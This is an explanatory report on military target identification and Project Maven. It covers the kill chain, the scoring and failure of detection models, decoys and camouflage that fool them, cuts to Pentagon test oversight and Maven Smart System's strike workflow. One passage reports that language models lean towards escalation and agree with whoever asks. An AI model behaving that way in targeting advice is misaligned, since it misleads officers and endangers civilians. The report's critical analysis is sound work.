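# Human-machine teaming in military target identification and the organisation of defence AI programmes

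## How a military target is found, identified and approved

Targeting means choosing what to attack in a war and how. Most of the work is examining satellite pictures, drone video, radar returns and intercepted signals. Someone has to notice an object, work out what it is, decide whether the law and the commander's orders permit an attack on it, and pick a weapon. In recent years armed forces have handed parts of this job to machine-learning software, which marks objects in imagery, proposes some of them as targets and suggests weapons, while people check and approve the results. Human-machine teaming is the general term for people and software each doing part of one task.

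Knowing how the process runs without software makes it easier to see which parts software can take over. The United States describes its procedure in some detail in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US services. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might engage. A target can be a building, a piece of equipment, a person, an organisation or something virtual, such as a website. NATO's equivalent manual, *AJP-3.9*, has a wider definition that includes whole areas and also covers attempts to change people's attitudes. The US recorded a reservation and kept the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

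### Six steps for one launcher

Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle under trees beside a road, and an analyst suspects it is a mobile missile launcher. US forces would follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers often call this sequence the "kill chain".

The search for a target starts before any image is collected, when intelligence staff work out where an enemy would plausibly hide launchers and point their sensors there. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* tells commanders to anticipate what a sensor may collect before they task it. A vehicle detected at this stage is only an "emerging target", which means the detection is good enough to deserve a closer look. Staff can pursue it at once, pass it to the planners for a later attack, discard it, or keep looking if they cannot yet tell what it is.

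Fixing the vehicle means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Staff direct more sensors at it, perhaps a drone with a better camera or a receiver that picks up its radio emissions. Before they move on, they need coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay exposed, and positive identification. Positive identification is based on observed characteristics, such as the vehicle's appearance, its electronic signals or its response to a friend-or-foe query. Under US doctrine, each regional command sets its own requirements for positive identification.

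Launchers drive away, so sensors must then track them without a break. If the sensors lose one, staff have to repeat the fix and possibly the find.

In the fourth step, confusingly called "target", staff check that an attack is permissible, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, clear friendly aircraft out of the way and obtain approval. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements. In the fifth, "engage", staff send the order to a crew, who carry out the attack while staff keep checking the vehicle's identity. Staff then use sensors again to assess whether the weapon hit and what it did. A confirmed miss may justify a second attack.

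Real operations are less orderly than this. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix a vehicle at almost the same time, then attack after a much shorter approval process. Allies use nearly the same sequence. In a national reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy describes a version that adds an "exploit" step after "engage" and also places positive identification in the "fix" step.

### Four decisions and who makes them

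Four separate judgments sit inside those steps, and public discussion often runs them together.

| Decision | The question about the launcher | Who normally answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is this a missile launcher, or a crane or a fuel lorry? | Intelligence and imagery analysts |
| Validation | Do the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance permit an attack on it? | A validation board for planned targets, operations staff for urgent ones; lawyers advise both |
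| Estimate of civilian harm | Who and what else would the weapon hit? | Analysts with special training in the method |
| Order to strike | Should we attack it now, with this weapon? | The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority |

(Rules of engagement are a government's or commander's directives on when and how its forces may fight. They are often stricter than the law.)

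Identification means establishing what an object is, and validation means checking whether the rules permit an attack on it. If an analyst correctly identifies a building as a hospital, validation should stop the attack. A wrong identification is more worrying because validation may not catch it. If the analyst mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, the validators may check "a launcher" against the rules, find that the rules allow attacks on launchers, and approve the strike. Even if every later step is carried out perfectly, the strike will hit the wrong vehicle. The Air Force acknowledges that validation depends on identification, calling positive identification "crucial to having a valid target". *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, also called the law of war) argues more broadly that commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence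 assessments and inherit their errors and cognitive biases.

A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target, which means reviewing whether analysts have characterised it correctly. Vetting is optional, and an unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the riskiest cases. So even before software was introduced, there were too few experts to review every target.

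The law of war imposes three main duties on an attacker:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and to limit civilian harm.

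The no-strike list is a database of hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, dams and other protected sites, and staff must check each target against the latest version before an attack. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has since replaced, the regional combatant commander approves the list. A site can lose its protection. A school becomes a lawful target if fighters store weapons in it, but a hospital does so only after its occupants have ignored a warning from the attacker. Some entries reflect policy rather than law, so an attack on a listed site is not automatically illegal, as one of the national reservations to the NATO manual states.

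The estimate of civilian harm follows a set method. Under the 2015 instruction the analyst works through five questions:

1. Do we have positive identification?
2. Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still do the job?
4. How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive, and does the decision need to go to a higher commander?

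For the launcher, the analyst would draw a hazard area around the aimpoint, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and look for houses inside it. If any houses remain inside it after every change of weapon or fuse, the analyst estimates how many people are likely to be there and applies a factor of 1.0 or 0.25 for the share who would become casualties. The result is rough, partly because the instruction allows imagery up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders against treating the numbers as "ground truth". The commander still has to judge proportionality by weighing the harm against the military gain.

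The same instruction contained a casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeded it, commanders normally had to refer the strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous enough without one.

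### Days or minutes

How much checking a target receives depends a good deal on when it is found. Planned targets follow the schedule of the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft their missions for a set period, usually 24 hours. Staff take 72 to 96 hours to prepare each order, so about five are in progress at any time, at stages from early planning to assessment. A launcher base that analysts have watched for months would go through this slower process, called deliberate targeting. Analysts build a file on it, a board validates it, and it joins the joint target list, or a separate restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. Commanders then nominate targets from those lists, and the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, approves a ranked selection.

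The vehicle under the trees cannot wait four days, so it falls under dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge too late for the plan. Staff may have to finish within minutes. The U.S. Air Force says the steps are essentially the same and only their timing differs. To save time, staff run steps in parallel, and commanders decide in advance which kinds of target take priority, how much risk is acceptable and who may approve a strike. The joint force commander can delegate approval of urgent strikes to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division.

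Faster attacks leave less time for analysis. The Air Force acknowledges that crews on such missions may give less thought to fuse settings and direction of approach, and may sometimes use a bomb poorly suited to the target. It lists mission failure, collateral damage and harm to friendly troops among the possible consequences. It also warns against assuming that planned targets are buildings and dynamic ones are vehicles, since planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets and a building can become an urgent target when someone important enters it.

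### More images than analysts

Find, fix, track and assess are the steps that consume the most surveillance, according to the Joint Chiefs, while target and engage consume staff time and decisions. The surveillance steps are where the system clogged first. In Iraq and Afghanistan US drones recorded more video than the available analysts could watch, and some of it went entirely unviewed, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

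Satellites make the problem far worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Taken literally, that means keeping up with Maxar's images alone would take about 31,000 analysts. The figure is an executive's illustration and deserves some caution, because Maxar has an interest in the scale of its own output and nobody needs to study every square kilometre of open ocean. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, analysts could not keep up, particularly as the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's do.

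Analysts also lost time gathering material from systems that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and 97 percent on gathering the data. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to the analysts' backlog.

Software is attractive because a detection model, a machine-learning model that marks and labels objects in sensor data, can scan every image and put a box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst then looks at the boxes. CSIS describes analysts as "validating" these labels. This usage is common but unfortunate, because confirming that a box contains a launcher checks the identification without settling whether anyone may attack the launcher.

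### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the order to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s and say they at first relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. They separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, because the two raise different problems. Software that marks a launcher in an image is processing intelligence, while software that ranks the launcher third on a list of things to bomb today is nominating a target. The second task goes partly beyond identifying the object, towards deciding what to do about it.

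The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both definitions come from the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The policy excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so target-recommendation software that cannot itself fire anything seems to fall outside it.

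In public debate, people more often speak of a "loop". The terms based on this word have no single official definition, but the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until an operator has selected it. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks the target by itself while an operator watches, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. With the person out of the loop, the weapon needs no approval and nobody can intervene after activation. People make their decision earlier in that case, when they choose to activate the weapon at a particular place and time.

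Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon can count as autonomous even while someone sits at a screen with a stop button. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as the political scientist Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often say it does.

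A decision-support system keeps a person in the loop by definition, because the strike needs a human order. Being in the loop can mean anything from an officer spending an hour with the imagery to an officer approving a recommendation after a glance.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects enemy radars and destroys them, could arguably have met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission autonomously, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator decides whether to attack. Just Security observes that, if so, the armed forces are using what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous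 one.

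## How detection models are trained, measured and tested

To train a detection model, people draw labelled boxes around objects in thousands of images, and a computer adjusts the model until its boxes match theirs. Testers then try the model on images left out of the training. Most of the public detail about how the Pentagon does this comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Project Maven came out in 2026. Official figures are scarce. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. Reviews of the book and interviews with Manson draw on the same reporting, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

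### Collecting and labelling

When the Maven team began in 2017, it had access to several years of drone video, but the footage sat in cupboards and did not work with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. Much of the team's early work was persuading other units to supply new footage. The team later had trouble getting data on submarines too, because the crews of P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The navy resisted at first but eventually shared the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared sensors and ships.

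A labeller then draws a box around each object in an image and names it from a fixed list, such as "tank", "lorry" or "person". A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The work is dull, but labellers have to be consistent. If one calls a vehicle a lorry and another calls the same type a launcher, the training data will be contradictory. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Several companies then tried, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government and took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

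In training, the model processes each image and outputs boxes, names and scores. A program measures how far these are from the labellers' answers and slightly changes the model's internal numbers, usually millions of them, to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole set of training images. Nobody gives the model a definition of a tank, so it learns to respond to whatever patterns of pixels went with the label "tank" in those images, which may include background details such as the colour of the sand.

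### Recall, precision and the threshold

Testers score the model on labelled images kept out of training. They count a detection as correct if the label is right and the model's box overlaps enough with the box drawn by the human labeller. The overlap must often be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if some go into training and others into the test, the score mostly measures how well the model remembers its training images.

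Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds: correct detections divided by correct detections plus misses.
- Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right: correct detections divided by correct detections plus false ones.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of false detections per square kilometre, per image or per hour of video. (Statisticians usually divide by the number of non-targets instead, but nobody can count the non-targets in a landscape.)

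The model gives each detection a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software hides detections that score below a chosen threshold. In an invented example, a model searches 1,000 square kilometres that contain 100 launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers found | False detections | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 91% | 0.5 |
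| 0.6 | 80 | 40 | 80% | 67% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 400 | 95% | 19% | 40 |

Every row shows the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 finds 45 more launchers and adds 395 false boxes. Someone could truthfully call this model either 95 percent or 19 percent accurate, so an "accuracy" figure means little on its own. Laboratories often avoid choosing a threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. That average is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't describe what a user will see on the screen.

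The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score were the probability that a box is right, a missed launcher did harm M and a wasted look did harm F. Showing the box would be worthwhile whenever the score exceeded F ÷ (F + M). If a miss were nine times as harmful as a wasted look, the threshold would be 0.1. In practice, scores are often poor estimates of probability, and they can stay high on images quite unlike the training data.

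The harm from an error also depends on where it happens and how the detection is used. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her military contacts distinguished a war at sea, where a miss hits water, from a war in a city, where it hits civilians. A low threshold can make sense if an analyst has time to check every detection, but it would be reckless if detections went straight to a weapon. Real targets are also usually rare, so false alarms burden the reviewer more than the table indicates.

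### From boxes to tracks

Maven's first algorithms, which the team took to Somalia in 2017, analysed each frame of video separately. An object detected in one frame might be missed in the next, so the boxes flickered on and off. The models also marked far too much. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work alongside the analysts and tune the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, because a blob could cover something on the person's shoulder, such as a weapon.

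Tracking software reduces flicker by joining detections across frames. It predicts where a vehicle should appear next and treats a detection near that spot as the same vehicle. A typical tracker starts a track only after several matches and keeps it for a few frames without a match, so it drops many one-frame false alarms and bridges short gaps in detection.

Tracking introduces errors of its own. When two similar lorries pass each other, the software can mistake one for the other, and the analyst ends up following the wrong one. Long gaps also end a track. According to Manson, spray on the lens could interrupt a small drone boat's tracking of a ship, especially if the boat had only one camera.

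### Jungle, snow and turretless tanks

Testing a model on images from the same desert as its training images gives little indication of how it will perform elsewhere. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift. The images in use differ from the training images, so the patterns that went with a label in training no longer do.

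Weather can have the same effect. In Ukraine the models failed to detect objects in snow. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. A change of sensor is another cause. A model trained on drone video taken at an angle has learned from the sides of vehicles, while a satellite mostly photographs roofs and may record far fewer pixels per vehicle. Radar images differ from both drone video and satellite photographs.

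An enemy can create such differences on purpose, without access to the software. Nets, branches and mud change a tank's outline and texture and can push its score below the threshold, which lowers recall. Inflatable or plywood tanks copy the outline and produce high-scoring false detections, which lowers precision. When an enemy uses both methods, changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because lowering it to detect the netted tanks also lets in more decoys.

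Decoys fool people too, but an analyst may wonder why a tank has stood in an open field for three days with no tracks leading up to it. A model that scores single images cannot use that information. Combining sensors helps. An inflatable tank has no warm engine, so an infrared camera may expose it unless the enemy has put a heater inside.

The usual remedy for these failures is retraining. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain their models on them. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent began to recover, Manson told The Wire China. The team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. But retraining took time, and commanders may most want the software to work in the opening days of a war. The team tried to prepare in advance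 for China. In 2023 it began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could identify a Chinese destroyer. Manson adds that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want.

Analysts' corrections supply more routine training data. When an analyst rejects a box or changes its label, developers can use the correction to train the next version, and NGA says it wants more of this feedback. But analysts correct the boxes the software shows them, and a tank that the model missed has no box. Unless someone also searches images in which the model found nothing, retraining will tend to reduce false alarms more than misses.

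### Maven's published accuracy

The earliest figure for Maven's accuracy is about 80 percent, for identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into its first combat trials, in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* took the figure from Defense One. But Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in the early Somalia deployment were wrong. The trials may have differed, but the two figures could also describe the same model. It might have found 80 percent of the vehicles while more than half of its detections were false.

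The best-known comparison with people appeared in a Bloomberg feature of February 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and about 30 percent in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the feature's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as the target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Identifying that disused tank in summer was much easier than identifying a moving one in snow would be.

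NGA has since made a stronger claim on an undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, which lists among Maven's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The phrase appears in a list of "key objectives" with which Maven has "successfully aided" the regional commands, so it might describe a goal that Maven has helped with rather than a result on every task.

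| Date | Conditions | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video, Middle East | About 80% "accuracy" | Trajectory Magazine |
| From 2017 | Drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| No exact date | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
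| "Long after" first use in Ukraine | Area searches | Ten false detections per km² | *Point, click, destroy* |
| February 2024 | Tanks in various imagery; snow | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%; Maven about 30% in snow | Bloomberg |
| Undated, later | Not stated | "Meet or exceed" human performance | NGA |

The Bloomberg figures are nearly three years old, so they are not a reliable guide to Maven's current performance. NGA's claim is plausible, since the agency has had years of new images, labels and retraining. But neither Bloomberg's figures nor NGA's claim includes the confidence threshold, the number of test images or the false-alarm rate. Both also omit who the human competitors were and how long they had with each image, and NGA's claim omits the objects, sensors and weather.

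Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The team also argued that comparing the software with people missed its purpose, which was to search areas too large for any group of people and pass the results to a person for checking. Speed can also matter more than an accuracy score. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and Maven later detected him in the same video in under a second. The result is impressive, but it comes from one clip, and a model that often mistook bushes for people could have found him just as quickly.

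### Who tests the models

Laboratory testing uses stored images whose contents the testers already know. The companies that build the models do some of this testing. NGA also runs an accreditation scheme with criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and records the results on a standard "model card", a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk (2025). Shared criteria are still better than none, even though NGA was assessing its own product in that case.

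Operational testing determines whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. A model that scores well in the laboratory may still fail these tests because the network is slow, the camera is dirty or the operators ignore the boxes it draws. Much of Maven's operational testing took place in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The corps timed them to fit a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, so developers soon learned whether their latest changes worked.

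Testing continues after the software reaches its users. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they contacted the developers, who improved it for a range of weather conditions. Such monitoring is quick, but it depends on soldiers noticing the problem.

The army unit and the developers in these exercises all wanted Maven to succeed. The Pentagon's testers for major weapons are more independent. Each service has its own test organisation, and the Air Force's does most of that service's testing. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the services' tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, which created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's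 *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Air Force's own testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. DOT&E has more influence because the press and Congress read its annual report.

### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. He said this would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, was doing for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

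Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the consequences a year later. Some processes had become simpler, but staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also records that the halt to contract work disrupted access to test data for about two months.

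The posts in GAO's table add up to 89 civilians in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so DOT&E regained some of the staff it had lost. Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Donald Norcross and other lawmakers give a higher starting figure, 126, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), and don't mention the partial recovery. The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173, and GAO gives several reasons for this besides the cuts. GAO's table sorts the posts by type of warfare, so it doesn't show how many of the lost staff worked on AI.

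Oversight of testing is a particular gap for fast-track programmes, which matters because software is often bought under faster rules. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

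Outsiders can also see less of the results. By 31 July 2026 the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO, 2026).

The 2027 budget request would shrink the office further, cutting funding for operational testing by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million (Department of War, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and the lawmakers say the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement. The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI is also short of staff, and had filled three of its ten posts by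 February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act in June 2026. The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those conditions would include snow, netting and inflatable tanks.

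## Maven Smart System: from detection to strike order on one screen

The US armed forces increasingly use Maven Smart System to get detections to people who can act on them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built most of the software. The system shows detections, other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and staff can take a target from first sighting to strike order without opening another program.

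At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Maven team had at first assumed that good detection models would be enough. When the team ran an exercise with an army headquarters, he said, it found an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. The models had sped up one analyst's work, but everyone further down the chain worked as slowly as before. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* gives an annotated transcript of the talk.

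### One target, click by click

The demonstration in Stanley's talk is one of the fullest public views of the software in use. The process starts with data, which can come from drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly.

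The table combines the demonstration with descriptions by CSIS and Probasco.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around an object in drone video or a satellite image | Confirms, corrects or rejects the label | The image, the box, the label and other sensors' data on the same place |
| Nomination | Adds the object to a shared target board | Selects the object and sends it to the board | The map, including friendly forces and no-strike sites such as hospitals |
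| Review | Tracks the target's progress and passes requests up the chain of command | Approves or dismisses the target | The target's entry, plus whatever data the person's role and clearance allow |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available units and aircraft | Picks one | Time to strike, distance, fuel and munitions |
| Order | Carries the order | Orders the strike | The target and the chosen option |
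| Damage assessment | Shows sensor footage and stores the result | Judges what the weapon did | Video or images taken after the strike |

Stanley's target was a car in a car park. Stanley described moving it onto the board as "Left click, right click, left click", according to Business Insider's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military wage war* (2026). The software then recommended a heavy machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle. According to Flecto's notes, the Stryker was 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target, and the final assessment was that the target had been destroyed with no collateral damage.

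The analyst who checks the label is in the best position to catch a wrong identification, because they have the image in front of them. People later in the process may work mainly from a board entry already labelled "launcher". But the label check is easy to rush. Kraus recounts that one officer told Manson about agreeing with the software in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), the officer was an army artillery targeter who had started out sceptical, and the screen gave little indication of why the software had flagged each object.

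Stanley's board did not clearly show where the legal check takes place. Its columns were "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete", with none specifically for validation. Probasco describes staff in exercises filtering potential targets down to lawful ones, so the check exists somewhere in the process. But the demonstration did not show whether the software would block an order if nobody had done it. That design choice is important because a tired officer can forget the check, and a block would prevent the officer from sending the order without it.

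Users can choose the criteria for ranking weapons. The published examples all concern speed and supply, not civilian harm, although a different weapon may spare a neighbouring house. If nobody adds civilian harm as a criterion, the top-ranked option may be the quickest but not the least harmful, and the officer has to notice the difference.

CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, partly because people still validate the labels. That may be true, but CSIS cites no measurement of rigour.

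### What language models add

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, came to Maven later than detection models. They speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find targets in imagery, as Manson explains in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

A user can ask a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from the system's data. The models can also search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. For example, if a detection model has marked lorries at the same depot on ten different nights, a language model might find that they always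 leave for the same wood the next morning, which an analyst looking at one image at a time could easily miss.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also lists tools that let users ask questions about documents they upload, build their own assistants, and look up which intelligence they may share with allies. Working out what can be shared is notoriously slow, so automating even part of it could save a lot of time.

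Palantir showed a more ambitious version in a 2023 video. According to VICE, an operator in the video receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment in eastern Europe. The operator asks a chatbot what the units might be, then uses it to order drone reconnaissance, generate several plans of attack and organise the jamming of enemy communications. The scenario was fictional and showed functions that Palantir planned to offer, so it isn't evidence of what US officers do with Maven today.

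Language models also make different mistakes from detection models. An analyst can check a detection model's box against the picture, but a language model's mistake is usually a false or misleading sentence that can read as smoothly as a true one. The model might invent a detail, leave out the caveat that made a report doubtful, or count one lorry twice because two reports mention it. To catch these mistakes, the reader has to check the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

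Manson also mentions that several studies have found that language models lean towards escalation, and that the models often agree with the person asking. An officer who asks which of five buildings is the headquarters may get a confident answer even if none of them is. Testing is also harder, because testers can check whether an image contains a tank but have no correct answer to compare a proposed plan with.

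The two kinds of error can also combine. A language model that looks for patterns in a detection model's output will inherit its false alarms, and may find a convincing pattern in four hundred detections that are really bushes. Making the language model check its answer before showing it probably catches some mistakes, but a model that misread a report once can misread it again. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows about these weaknesses but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

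### Scarlet Dragon and the cell of 20

The army headquarters in Stanley's story belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed much of the targeting workflow in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. In a recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, soldiers practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it while receiving targeting data through Maven.

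General John Cogbill of the corps explained in MeriTalk (2024) that the original idea was to search images of a wide area with AI, identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire. C4ISRNET reports him saying that the corps could now complete such a "target pass" in under a minute. The figure does not measure how much of that time anyone spent looking at the target.

The best-known result comes from Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

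Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They studied how the corps and its suppliers built the software and deliberately left out operational details, so they don't define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the share of targets that were correct. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged progress by how efficient targeting was. The comparison is probably about throughput, the number of targets a cell can process in a given time.

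Throughput does not measure accuracy. A cell that approves 50 targets as launchers in an hour has the same throughput even if 20 of them are fuel lorries. If software lets the same people process twice as many targets at the same error rate, they will also make twice as many mistakes.

The headcounts may not be comparable either. The 20 presumably excludes the Palantir engineers who worked alongside the soldiers in the exercises and the many people elsewhere who label images and maintain the models, while the 2,000 seems to include many support staff. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, whereas the exercises used simulations and practice targets. Even if the true ratio were ten to one instead of a hundred to one, the saving would still be very large. A large saving is plausible because staff without the software have to collect data, match munitions and request permission by hand.

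Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, which may be plenty to dismiss something that is obviously a bush but is very little to judge a vehicle parked beside a block of flats.

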